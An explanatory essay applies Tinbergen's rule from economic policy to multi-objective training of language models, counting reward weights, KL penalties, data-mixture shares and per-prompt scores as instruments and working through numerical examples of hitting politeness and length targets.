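# Tinbergen's rule and the training of AI models: can one training signal hit several behavioural targets?

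## How training steers a language model, and the counting question

Tinbergen's rule, from the theory of economic policy, says that a policymaker who wants to hit several numerical targets needs at least as many independent instruments as targets. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen developed it in the early 1950s for governments, whose targets were figures such as the level of employment or the balance of payments, and whose instruments were things a minister can set, such as tax rates. Developers of AI language models face a problem that seems similar. Suppose a developer wants to use one training run to make a model politer, no less accurate and shorter in its answers. The rule would exclude this if the run were a single instrument and each wish a separate target, so whether it applies depends on what counts as an instrument and what counts as a target.

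Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, described a policy problem as an ordinary economic model solved in reverse. An economist normally takes the tax rate as known and works out employment, while a policymaker starts with the employment target and works out the tax rate. A developer is in the policymaker's position, starting with the behaviour they want and working out the settings of the training run. Developers often have such goals. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) mentions developers who want to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) without losing helpfulness, or to correct a political tilt without changing accuracy or style. Machine-learning researchers study these problems as multi-objective or multi-reward training, apparently without reference to Tinbergen, so anyone applying his rule to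 a model has to derive the connection.

### What a training run changes

A language model is, mathematically, a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, it assigns every possible response y a probability π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The same question can therefore get a polite answer one time and a curt one the next. Training changes these probabilities. Machine-learning papers call the distribution a "policy", which here has nothing to do with economic policy.

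Developers first train a model on a very large body of text and then adjust it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this adjustment, covers two basic methods. One is fine-tuning on example answers, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. To make a model polite, the developer supplies polite examples. The model also imitates whatever else the examples have in common, such as their length or their errors.

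The other way is reinforcement learning. The model produces responses of its own, a reward function gives each of them a number, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Nobody has to write the ideal answer. Sometimes a short program can serve as the reward function, for instance when it checks the answer to a sum or counts tokens. For politeness or helpfulness there is no such program, and developers commonly use a reward model, a second model that they fit to human preferences. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The fitting procedure then looks for scores r that make those choices probable under the formula

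P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A lead of one point predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Lambert points out that only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. The choices record which response people liked, but not why. Politeness, accuracy and length all go into one score, so a developer has no obvious way to reward one of them more.

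Many developers therefore build the reward from parts. They score each response several times, once for each quality they care about, multiply each score by a number and add the results:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y).

The scores r₁, r₂ and so on are reward components, and the multipliers w₁, w₂ and so on are reward weights. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, call this weighted sum the dominant practical way to handle several rewards. They consider it a poor one because the weights give unreliable control when the scores are on different scales.

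The number of components can be small or very large. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses two, the score from a reward model and a penalty of λ points for every hundred tokens. λ was set to 0, 4 or 8, so a 300-token answer lost 12 points at the middle setting. Gaebler and colleagues turned the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models, a long document on how those models should behave, into 329 separately scored criteria. They kept 89 for their experiments, mostly because scores on the rest hardly varied across the responses they had. A language model judged each response on each criterion, and the researchers estimated starting weights from rankings that a model had made using the constitution. They then changed selected weights by hand. Finally, they combined the two kinds of training by picking the highest-scoring of several candidate responses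 to each prompt and fine-tuning the model on those.

One more term completes the usual objective. Training on reward alone can push a model into odd corners where the score is high and the text is bad, and Lambert gives repeated passages and sudden switches of language as examples. To prevent this, developers keep a copy of the model from before this stage of training, the reference model, and charge the new model for moving away from it. Training then maximises

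average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution π has moved from the reference distribution π_ref. It is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the new model often produces responses that the reference model would almost never have produced. The coefficient β sets the size of the charge.

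Suppose that 40% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are polite, and that training changes only this share, leaving the relative probabilities within the polite answers and within the others unchanged. Raising the share to 60% gives a divergence of about 0.08. Raising it to 99% gives about 0.86, more than ten times as much. Divergence rises faster as the share approaches 100%, so with a large β the added penalty may exceed the extra reward.

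Practice is less uniform than this outline. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10*, part of the course that accompanies the book, that developers treat the penalty in different ways when a program can check the answers. The "one training run" in the opening example is also a simplification, because the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds.

### How a behaviour becomes a number

Tinbergen's rule concerns numerical targets, so a goal such as "politer" must first be expressed as a number. Developers usually do this by having the model answer a fixed set of test prompts and having a judge, either a person or another language model, mark each answer as polite or not. The measured outcome is the share of answers marked polite. This is the average of f(x, y) over the test prompts x and the model's responses y, where f is 1 for a polite answer and 0 for any other. Length can be measured the same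 way, with f as the number of tokens, and so can accuracy, with f equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. A target is a value that the developer wants such an average to take, for example 60% polite answers.

An average such as 60% polite answers describes the model's distribution of responses rather than any single response. It also depends on the prompts and the judge, so a different test set or a stricter judge would give the same model a different figure. Even an exact target has a tolerance in practice because of sampling error. If the true share is 60% and the developer samples 1,000 answers independently, the measured share will fall within about three percentage points of 60% about 95% of the time. Lambert's introduction to reinforcement learning gives an everyday example of a target with a tolerance, in which a thermostat set to 70°F earns a reward of 1 whenever the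 room is within two degrees of that temperature.

Some behaviours cannot be identified from a single answer. For example, the wording of a model's praise for a poem does not show whether the praise is sincere or sycophantic. To measure sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues had models rate the same piece of writing twice on a five-point scale, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it, and took the average gap between the two ratings. To measure gender bias, they counted how often a model's job recommendations matched the stereotype for the person's apparent gender. A model that ignored names would score 50%. To measure political lean, they used a judge model to estimate whether liberal or conservative Americans would prefer a response.

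Whether a training run counts as a success can depend on how the developer defines the outcomes. In one of many results they report, Liang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on a plain sum of rewards and tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The share of answers in the required format rose from 48% to 88%, while the share of correct answers fell from 34% to 30%. The share that were both correct and in the right format rose from about 17% to 27%. A developer who wanted more usable answers would call this progress, but one who had promised not to reduce accuracy would not.

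### Exact values, limits and maxima

The opening wish mixes different kinds of goal. "No less accurate" sets a floor. "Shorter" could mean a ceiling, such as an average of at most 200 tokens, or as short as possible. "Politer" could mean a politeness rate of exactly 60%, if the developer thinks constant courtesy grates, or as polite as possible. Only exact values count as targets under Tinbergen's rule.

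The difference is clearest with length, because length is easy to measure and researchers have written rewards for every case. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives separate formulas for "equal to", "more than", "less than" and "between". The table shows these formulas with example numbers, and its last row adds a plain length penalty like the one Lamparth and colleagues used.

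| Goal for the length L | Reward | Reward for a 250-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 200 tokens | minus the distance between L and 200 | −50 |
| At least 200 tokens | −max(0, 200 − L) | 0 |
| At most 200 tokens | −max(0, L − 200) | −50 |
| Between 150 and 300 tokens | −max(0, 150 − L) − max(0, L − 300) | 0 |
| As short as possible | −L | −250 |

With a ceiling of 200 tokens, responses of 120 and 190 tokens score the same on length, so the rest of the reward determines which is favoured. An exact target of 200 would score them differently. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the same contrast in two modes of an earlier method called L1. In exact mode, the model loses 0.0003 points of reward for each token by which it misses the requested length, so an answer 1,000 tokens too short or too long loses 0.3 points. In max mode, the model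 loses points only for exceeding the requested length.

All these formulas score one response at a time, which is stricter than setting a target for the average length. A model can average 200 tokens by giving 50-token answers to easy questions and 350-token answers to hard ones, but the exact-length reward would penalise nearly all of those answers.

*LACONIC* (2026) constrains the average instead. This training method rewards accuracy while keeping the mean length of responses under a budget. The developer chooses the budget, and the procedure adjusts the weight on length during training. This is a small example of Tinbergen's reversal, in which the outcome is known and the setting is unknown. One experiment used budgets of 1,000, 1,500, 1,750 and 2,000 tokens with DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model that tends to write long answers without such a limit. Average length quickly fell below the budget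 and then stayed close to it.

A limit counts as a target only if it changes what the model does. If a model would stay under a token ceiling anyway, the developer can ignore the ceiling. If every extra token helps accuracy, the model ends up at the ceiling, which then acts as an exact target. A developer often cannot tell beforehand which of these will happen. The floor under accuracy in the opening example could require no instrument, or it could require one just as a target would.

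Maximising more than one quantity raises a different difficulty. With one quantity, the developer can always aim to make it as high as possible. With two, such as politeness and brevity, the most polite model usually won't be the briefest, and Liang and colleagues note that in general no single model maximises every reward at once. A weighted sum of the rewards gives the developer a single quantity to maximise, but the weights then determine how much of one quality the model loses to gain more of another.

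### Three questions

How far Tinbergen's rule constrains the developer depends on three questions. The first is how many instruments a training signal contains. An instrument is a quantity that the trainer can set freely and that affects outcomes. Reinforcement learning may involve many instruments, even though it gives each response a single number. That number may come from 89 components, each with its own weight, and the trainer also chooses β and the prompts. The instruments in a set of example answers are even harder to count, because every example was a choice.

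The next question is whether the instruments are independent, meaning that no combination of the others can reproduce the effects of any one of them. Each may still affect every target. Two settings with different names can be equivalent. Lamparth and colleagues observe that multiplying the whole reward by some factor has the same effect on the best attainable model as dividing β by that factor, so doubling every reward weight is equivalent to halving β.

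Counting unwanted side effects raises the number of targets. The opening wish covers three behaviours, but the developer surely also wants the model not to become more sycophantic, more partisan or overconfident. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the length penalty shortened the answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

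## Tinbergen's rule and what it requires

Tinbergen began with an econometric model, a set of equations whose coefficients economists estimate from past observations. In *Targets and Instruments* (Tinbergen, 2018), an encyclopedia entry reissued after his death, he sorted the quantities in such a model into targets, instruments, data and "irrelevant" variables. Data are facts the policymaker has to accept, such as foreign demand for the country's exports. Irrelevant variables affect how the economy works, but the policymaker has no target for them.

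A made-up economy shows how these fit together. Households spend three quarters of national income, and businesses invest 10. Exports are 40, and imports equal a quarter of income. Income is the sum of household spending, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Combining these equations gives

income = 100 + 2 × government spending.

An economist who knows that the government will spend 40 can calculate that income will be 180. A minister who wants an income of 200 solves the same equation for government spending and gets 50. Household spending and imports also change, but the minister has no targets for them and can accept whatever values result.

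Now suppose the minister also wants exports to equal imports. Imports equal exports of 40 only when income is 160, which requires government spending of 30. Spending of 50 gives the desired income but a trade deficit of 10, so no level of spending achieves both aims.

Tinbergen explained such failures by counting equations and unknowns. This economy has four equations, which the economist solves for household spending, imports, income and the trade balance, given government spending. The minister has already fixed income and the trade balance, so only household spending, imports and government spending are unknown, and three unknowns can't in general satisfy four equations. Another instrument would supply the missing unknown. Household spending and imports, the irrelevant variables, are unknown to both the economist and the minister, so the minister has as many unknowns as equations only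 when there are as many instruments as targets. There is then generally exactly one solution. A policymaker with more instruments than targets can fix the spare ones at any convenient value and solve for the rest, so economists usually state the rule as requiring at least as many instruments as targets.

Once the irrelevant variables have been eliminated, what remains of a linear model is

y = Az + b.

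Here y lists the outcomes for which the policymaker has targets, z lists the instrument settings, and b gives the outcomes when every instrument is at zero. The effect matrix A has a row for each target and a column for each instrument. Each entry is the change in one outcome when one instrument rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. In the made-up economy, one more unit of government spending raises income by 2 and worsens the trade balance by 0.5, so the column for spending is (2, −0.5).

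### The rank condition

Suppose the minister adds an income tax as a second instrument, and households spend three quarters of what remains after tax. One unit of tax lowers income by 1.5 and improves the trade balance by 0.375. The minister has two instruments for two targets but still can't reach both, because the tax column (−1.5, 0.375) is the spending column multiplied by −0.75. Cutting spending by three quarters of a unit therefore has the same effect on both targets as raising the tax by one unit. Both instruments affect trade only by changing income. HET Website's *The Burden of the Debt and Functional Finance* calls this a "common funnel" and illustrates it with government spending and the money supply, which in a simple model affect inflation only through total demand.

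A policymaker can hit any chosen values of K targets if, and only if, the effect matrix A has rank K, which means that K of its columns are independent of one another. Each column is the direction in which one instrument moves the outcomes, and combining instruments means adding multiples of these directions. With two targets, the possible outcomes form a plane. Two independent directions cover the whole plane, but a single direction covers only a line, as do two directions when one is a multiple of the other.

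A matrix can't have a higher rank than its number of columns, so at least K instruments are necessary. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) point out in *The theory of economic policy* that this isn't sufficient, because the instruments may be "unable to generate separate effects". The instruments don't all have to be independent, so five are enough for two targets if at least two of them are independent.

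Even when the number of instruments equals the number of targets, there can also be too few instruments for some of the targets. Tinbergen's entry describes a system of four equations and four unknowns that fails in this way. A policymaker with four targets would face the same problem if three instruments affected only income and employment, and the fourth affected only inflation and the trade balance. The policymaker would have one instrument to spare for the first pair of targets and one too few for the second.

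The targets also need to be checked for redundancy and contradiction. A developer who wants 60% of answers to be polite and 40% not to be polite has set only one target, because the second figure follows from the first. Asking for 60% polite and 50% not polite would be contradictory, and no number of instruments could achieve both.

### Two instruments that both affect two targets

The condition is easier to see with numbers from a training problem. Suppose that a developer can change two reward weights, one on courtesy and one on detail. Let z₁ and z₂ be the changes in these weights, y₁ the resulting change in politeness and y₂ the resulting change in answer length. The units could be ten percentage points of politeness and a hundred tokens. Assume that

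y₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂

y₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂.

Each weight affects both outcomes, one twice as much as the other. These figures are invented, and real reward weights may not act so simply.

The developer wants politeness to rise by 1 and length to stay the same, so the targets are (1, 0). Raising the courtesy weight by 1 and leaving the detail weight alone gives (1, 0.5), so responses are polite enough but too long. Raising it by only 0.8 gives (0.8, 0.4) and misses both targets. *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule* reaches a comparable result in a growth model, where a central bank that has one instrument and aims at both inflation and employment generally misses both.

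With both weights, the developer can hit both targets. The second equation requires z₂ to be −0.5z₁ to keep length the same. Substituting that into the first equation gives 0.75z₁ = 1, so z₁ is 1.33 and z₂ is −0.67. The courtesy weight has to rise by more than 1 because lowering the detail weight also reduces politeness.

If the effects of the detail weight were instead 0.5 on politeness and 0.25 on length, length would always change by half as much as politeness, however the developer set the two weights. The developer could not hit the targets (1, 0). They could still hit (1, 0.5), but only because those targets happen to lie on the one line that the weights can reach.

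### The one-to-one misreading

People often take the rule to mean that each target should have its own instrument. *Beyond the "Tinbergen Rule" in Policy Design* (Del Rio and Howlett, 2013) reports that writers on public policy commonly cite a one-to-one ratio of instruments to targets as the best design and credit this idea to Tinbergen. It also quotes his 1952 book *On the Theory of Economic Policy*, where he wrote that complicated systems of economic policy "will almost invariably be a mixture of instruments".

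Tinbergen was more explicit in the encyclopedia entry. He wrote that it is usually wrong to think, as some politicians do, of the tax rate as the instrument for balancing the budget, the exchange rate as the one for the balance of payments and the wage rate as the one for employment. That would be right only if each instrument changed its own target and no others, which would make every off-diagonal entry in the effect matrix zero. Normally some of those entries are not zero.

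The courtesy and detail weights show what this means in practice. Solving the two equations for any pair of targets t₁ and t₂ gives

z₁ = 1.33t₁ − 0.67t₂

z₂ = −0.67t₁ + 1.33t₂.

If the developer changes only the politeness target, both weights have to change. Neither weight is tied to a single target, but the developer can hit any pair of target values by setting the two weights together.

An instrument can therefore affect several targets without violating the rule. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the loss of accuracy from the length penalty was an ordinary off-diagonal effect. The developer could still meet targets for both length and accuracy by adding an instrument that changed the two in a different proportion, even if that instrument also affected length.

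Del Rio and Howlett conclude that the "Tinbergen maxim" has little use outside the simplest cases. This is a fair criticism of matching one instrument to each target, but the rank condition already allows every instrument to affect every target. The rank condition is less help with their other objection, which is that real policies often come from several governments or departments, each with its own aims and favoured instruments.

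### When separate offices set the instruments

In *Problems of planning economic policy* (Tinbergen, 1998), Tinbergen called the single central policymaker a "fiction", though a useful one. The fiction is harmless for some effect matrices. For example, if the detail weight had no effect on politeness, one person could set the courtesy weight for politeness, and a colleague could then set the detail weight for length without changing politeness. Tinbergen noted that in economies with this kind of ordering, some ministers can decide independently of others and still reach the best policy.

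When every instrument affects every target, independent decisions can go badly wrong. The Canadian economist Robert Mundell explained why in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy* (1962), which considers a country with a fixed exchange rate and no trade controls. The country has two aims, full employment without inflation and a balance of payments in equilibrium, and two instruments, the interest rate and the government's budget surplus. Both instruments change spending at home, and therefore imports. They would be dependent if that were their only effect, but a higher interest rate also attracts capital from abroad.

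Suppose the country has full employment and a payments deficit. The treasury is responsible for the balance of payments, and the central bank is responsible for employment. The treasury raises the budget surplus. Imports fall and the deficit closes, but lower spending also reduces employment, so the central bank cuts the interest rate. Employment recovers, but capital leaves the country and the payments deficit returns, larger than at the start, and it grows with each further round.

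Mundell then swapped the two jobs. The central bank raises the interest rate to close the payments deficit, and the treasury reduces the budget surplus to protect employment. The deficit returns after this round too, but it is smaller, and repeated rounds bring the country to both targets. Economists call the choice of which office pursues which target the assignment problem.

Both arrangements use the same two instruments and have the same solution. As Mundell pointed out, a policymaker can use Tinbergen's principle to determine whether a solution exists and where it lies, but not whether a particular way of adjusting the instruments will reach it.

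Mundell's reasoning about central banks and treasuries also applies to two teams that tune one model. Suppose the politeness team and the length team take turns, each resetting one weight until its own measure is on target and ignoring the other measure. In the right pairing, the politeness team controls the courtesy weight and the length team controls the detail weight. In the wrong pairing, the teams swap weights. The team that controls the courtesy weight moves first in both cases. The table tracks both pairings, using the two equations above and the targets (1, 0).

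| Round | Right pairing: weights | Right pairing: outcome | Wrong pairing: weights | Wrong pairing: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | (0.75, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (1.25, −0.63) | (0.94, 0) | (−4, 10) | (1, 8) |
| 3 | (1.31, −0.66) | (0.98, 0) | (−20, 42) | (1, 32) |

With the right pairing, the error shrinks by three quarters each round, from 1 to 0.25 to 0.06, while with the wrong pairing the error in length quadruples, from 2 to 8 to 32. The politeness team might not suspect anything, because its own measure would be back on target at the end of every round. If the teams moved at the same time, the error would halve each round with the right pairing and double with the wrong one. Mundell likewise noted that his conclusion doesn't depend on the offices taking turns.

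The factor of a quarter is the product of the two cross effects (0.5 × 0.5) divided by the product of the two effects that the teams rely on (1 × 1). Swapping the teams' jobs inverts the fraction, giving 4. With two instruments, one of the two pairings therefore always works, unless the two products are equal in size.

The right pairing depends on relative effects, so a team that picked the instrument with the largest effect on its own measure could easily choose wrongly. HET Website compares this to comparative advantage in trade. Suppose one unit of the courtesy weight raises politeness by 4 and length by 3, while one unit of the detail weight raises politeness by 1 and length by 2. The courtesy weight is the stronger instrument for both targets, but the length team should still control the detail weight, because the error then shrinks to three eighths of its size in each round. If the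 teams swapped weights, the error would grow by a factor of 8/3 in each round.

With more teams, simultaneous corrections can miss the targets by a growing margin even when every team has the right instrument. Suppose four teams each have their own behaviour and instrument, and each instrument moves the other three behaviours half as much as its own. The effect matrix has full rank, and if each behaviour needs to rise by 1, raising every instrument by 0.4 achieves this. But if all four teams start from the same version of the model and each corrects its own shortfall in full, they all raise their instruments by 1, and every behaviour rises by 2.5. In the next round they all overcorrect in the other direction, and the error grows by half each round. This particular system would reach its targets if the teams took turns or made smaller corrections.

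These failures come from giving each team a single measure to watch. Kydland (1976), in *Decentralized Stabilization Policies*, considered that unrealistic for governments, whose offices usually care about all the main targets but weight them differently. He simulated a small model of the US economy in which the central bank set the interest rate and the fiscal authorities set the budget deficit, each taking the other's behaviour into account. When he swapped their priorities, so that each put more weight on the "wrong" target, the economy still approached its targets, but more slowly. When he added random shocks, the swap more than doubled the variance of output but hardly changed the variance of the balance of payments.

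This suggests that a developer give every team the full set of measures, even if each team has its own priority. The evidence is limited because it comes from one simple economic model that also penalised the offices for changing their instruments abruptly. A developer who has estimated the whole effect matrix can more simply solve for all the weights together, without the rounds of adjustment.

Shared measures don't help when teams disagree about a target's value. If one team wants 60% polite answers and another wants 80%, they can't both succeed, however many instruments they have. Acocella and colleagues analyse such conflicts as games. When only one player has enough independent instruments for its targets, that player achieves the value it wants for the shared target and the others have no influence on it. When two players both have enough and want different values, the game has no equilibrium.

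### The rule's assumptions

The equation y = Az + b is linear, so doubling the change in an instrument doubles its effect. Tinbergen considered this harmless for small changes but a limitation for large ones. A politeness rate can't exceed 100%, so an instrument that raises it by ten points from 40% can't do the same from 95%. When effects are nonlinear like this, the effect matrix describes small changes from a particular starting point, and its entries, or even its rank, may differ at other starting points.

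Linearity also means that the joint effect of two instruments is the sum of their separate effects. Del Rio and Howlett describe some policies where two instruments together achieve less than that sum and others where they achieve more. This is another meaning of "interaction" between instruments. Unlike off-diagonal effects, this kind of interaction takes a problem outside the linear rule, although a solution may still exist.

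The rank condition determines whether suitable settings exist, but to find them the policymaker also has to know the size of each effect. Suppose the cross effects of the two reward weights are 0.6 but the developer believes they are 0.5. The calculated settings of 1.33 and −0.67 then produce (0.93, 0.13) instead of (1, 0). Tinbergen wanted models that fitted past data closely, with each coefficient more than three times its standard error, and admitted that economists rarely achieve this. Henri Theil and William Brainard later developed methods for policymakers who have too few instruments or are unsure of their effects.

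Fixed, exact targets are also a simplification. In *Problems of planning economic policy*, Tinbergen described the true problem as maximising social welfare over time. Economists know too little to do that, so they often assume that meeting a set of targets, such as full employment and stable prices, maximises welfare. A developer who settles on 60% polite answers makes a similar assumption. They can use the rule to check whether 60% is attainable along with their other targets, but not whether 55% would serve users better.

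Finally, the rule assumes that the system does not react to the policy. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people may change their behaviour when they learn what the government plans, and the old effect matrix may then no longer apply. A developer who uses the rule likewise assumes that the matrix stays the same while training changes the model. The rule in this form also covers only a single choice of settings. A policymaker who can reset an instrument over time may be able to do more with it.

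### Limits on the instruments

A solution to y = Az + b can require an impossible setting. Tinbergen's examples were prices, which can't be negative, and nominal wages, which governments in industrial countries can hardly ever reduce. If the solution violates such a limit, the policymaker may do best to hold that instrument at the limit. The instrument is then no longer an unknown, so the problem has one unknown too few. The policymaker has to find another instrument or give up a target. Tinbergen suggested a foreign loan as an extra instrument for balancing a country's payments.

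The same thing can happen with reward weights. In the example with courtesy and detail, the solution lowers the detail weight by 0.67. If that weight starts at 0.5 and the developer doesn't want it to go below zero, it can fall by only 0.5. With the detail weight at zero, the developer can raise the courtesy weight by 1.25 to hit the politeness target, but answers become 0.125 units longer. Raising the courtesy weight by only 1 keeps the length unchanged but gives 0.75 of the desired increase in politeness. The rank of the effect matrix is still 2, but the developer now has only one instrument to adjust.

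A policymaker who also prefers particular values for the instruments faces a similar problem. Acocella and colleagues note that these preferences are in effect extra targets. A policymaker with two outcomes to hit and a preferred value for each of two instruments has four targets but only two instruments.

Limits do less harm when the policymaker has more instruments than targets. Tinbergen described a case in which two unknowns remain after the policymaker has used every equation, and three limits confine them to a triangle. Every point in the triangle hits all the targets, so the policymaker can use linear programming to choose the point that maximises something else. A developer with four independent ways to influence politeness and length could likewise choose, from the settings that hit both targets, the one that makes answers most accurate.

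## Whether one training signal is one instrument

Reinforcement learning gives each response one number, the reward. If that number counts as one instrument, it can in general hit only one target, so a developer who trains on a single reward could set a model's politeness or the length of its answers, but not both.

The last step is sound, because an effect matrix with one column has a rank of at most one. The mistake is to treat the score of a response as the instrument. The trainer sets the rule that gives every response its score, and that rule can contain many separate choices. Similarly, each household receives one income tax bill, but a government that sets a separate rate for each of ten income bands has ten instruments. For a prompt with a thousand possible responses, a reward function assigns a thousand scores, and in principle the trainer can choose each separately.

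### Writing a reward for a chosen model

Whether those numbers work as independent instruments depends on what training does with them. For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). Define a new model by

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the training objective turns the objective into

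β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_r).

The first term is the same for every model π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the best model. Training in effect multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took this formula from earlier work and inverted it:

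r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

"Direct Preference Optimization" describes a way to train models on human preferences without fitting a separate reward model. It does not discuss how many targets a reward can hit, but the answer follows directly from its formula. The trainer can substitute any desired model for π, and the formula gives a reward for which that model is the best.

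The table does this for a made-up prompt with four kinds of answer, taking β as 1 and the prompt term as 0.

| Kind of answer | Reference model | Desired model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and short | 10% | 40% | 1.39 |
| Polite and long | 30% | 20% | −0.41 |
| Curt and short | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Curt and long | 30% | 10% | −1.10 |

In the reference model, 40% of answers are polite and 40% are short. In the desired model, 60% are polite, 70% are short, and 40% are both, so this one reward hits three exact targets.

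The four rewards count as only three instruments, because adding the same constant to all of them has no effect. Three is also the largest number of independent targets the example allows, because those three shares determine all four probabilities. With N possible responses to a prompt, a reward that can be set freely for each response supplies N − 1 instruments, one for each probability the model can vary independently. One reward can therefore hit any number of targets, provided that some model could meet them all at once.

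The formula also requires the desired model to have the same support as the reference model, meaning that both give a positive probability to the same responses. No finite reward can produce a response that the reference model never gives, or completely remove one that it does give. This hardly matters in theory, because language models give almost every response some probability, but very rare responses are still hard to train in practice. A response with a probability of one in a billion would reach 50% if its reward were only about 21β higher than that of the others, but an algorithm that learns from the model's own samples would almost never see that response, and so would almost never reward it.

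Training also falls short of the best model in more ordinary cases. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward available at each distance from the reference model and compared it with the reward training achieved on a safety task and a summarisation task. Three common training algorithms, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed well below that maximum, but sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one came close. A developer who derived a reward from the formula would still have to measure the trained model and correct the reward.

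### One weight on a fixed reward

The argument that one number is one instrument holds when the trainer can change only one number. Suppose a developer has a fixed reward that gives one point for politeness and one for brevity, and can change only the weight w that multiplies this reward. With the reference model in the table and β at 1, a weight of 1.10 gives 60% polite answers and 60% short ones, and a weight of 1.67 gives 70% of each. Polite and short answers are equally common in the reference model and earn the same reward, so their shares are equal at every weight, and no weight gives 60% polite answers and 70% short ones.

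Changing w moves the outcome along a single path through the plane of possible outcomes. The path is straight here, but with most rewards it would be curved. Either way it has no area, so almost every pair of exact targets lies off it. Changing β only moves the outcome along the same path, because the formula depends only on the ratio w/β.

The developer may be able to hit both targets if each is a range instead of an exact value. If each share may be up to five percentage points off target, a weight of 1.38 works, giving 65% polite answers and 65% short ones. With a tolerance of three points, no weight works.

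Gaebler and colleagues traced such a curve for three trained models. When they raised the weight on fulfilling the user's request and held the other weights fixed, the models became both more helpful and more harmful. This is partly because they used only prompts where the more helpful of two responses was also less safe. A developer who can adjust only this weight can choose a point on the curve but can't set helpfulness and harmfulness separately.

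They then varied a second setting, which raised the reward for conservative arguments and lowered the reward for liberal ones by the same amount. This changed the models' political lean and left harmfulness fairly stable. Raising the helpfulness weight made some models more liberal, so the two settings were not completely separate, but together they could still hit one target for political lean and one for helpfulness. Those two choices would then determine harmfulness.

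### Counting the instruments

Most developers fall between writing every score freely and changing only one weight. For these cases, the closed formula gives the count, assuming that training finds the best model.

With k reward components, the best model depends only on the ratios w₁/β, …, wₖ/β, so the k weights and β together provide only k instruments. Letting β vary adds an instrument only if the developer has restricted the weights, for example by making them add up to 1. Lamparth and colleagues held β at 0.02 and left the reward model's score unscaled, so the length penalty was their only instrument.

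Without a KL penalty, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes nothing, so k weights supply only k − 1 instruments. The best model then always gives the highest-scoring response. Unless responses tie, it can be polite 60% of the time only if a polite response scores highest on 60% of the prompts. Gaebler and colleagues select the best candidate, and doubling all 89 of their weights doesn't change which one scores highest, so the weights supply at most 88 instruments. The number of candidates could be another, because a larger pool makes the selection stricter.

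In fine-tuning on example answers, the corresponding settings are often the shares of different data sources. The shares of k sources add up to 1, so they supply k − 1 instruments. Suppose that one source has 90% polite answers with an average length of 300 tokens, and a second has 20% polite answers with an average of 100 tokens. Suppose also that the trained model imitates the mixture exactly. To get 60% polite answers, the developer must take 57% of the examples from the first source, which fixes the average length at 214 tokens. A third source, with 80% polite answers and an average of 100 tokens, supplies a second instrument. Shares of 25%, 37.5% and 37.5% for the three sources, in that order, give 60% polite answers with an average of 150 tokens.

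A source's share of the data can't be negative, so even with enough sources the developer can only reach outcomes that lie between those of the sources. Someone who writes the examples individually has far more freedom, and can make 60% of them polite and 70% short. If training stops before the model fully imitates the data, the amount of training is another instrument.

Using different rewards for different types of prompt multiplies the number of instruments. A developer who sets two weights separately for coding questions, medical questions and casual conversation has six instruments, as long as the model can tell the types apart. That is more than the developer needs if the targets are averages across all prompts. But if the developer wants a particular politeness and length for each type, there are also six targets. Changing how often each type of prompt appears in training adds no instruments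 in the ideal case, because the formula gives the best model for each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the proportions can matter.

| What the trainer can change | Largest number of instruments |
|---|---|
| One weight on a fixed reward, β or both | 1 |
| k weights, with or without β | k |
| k weights that add up to 1, with β fixed | k − 1 |
| Shares of k data sources | k − 1 |
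| k weights for each of m types of prompt | k × m |
| Every score for a prompt with N possible responses | N − 1 |

These are upper limits, because instruments with different names can still have proportional effects.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Nobody can score every possible response by hand. A developer who fits a reward model to human preferences lets the data and the fitting procedure set most of the scores, and so gives up most of them as instruments.

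The data don't fully determine the scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt fits the data equally well, but Rafailov and colleagues show that this doesn't change which model is best. A more serious gap is that the data don't record why people chose an answer, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this.

Even a correct ranking of all responses isn't enough to set their probabilities. Suppose the reference model finds three answers equally likely and β is 1. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the top answer a probability of 67%, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 give it more than 99.9%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a developer who needs 67% also has to get the gaps between the scores right.

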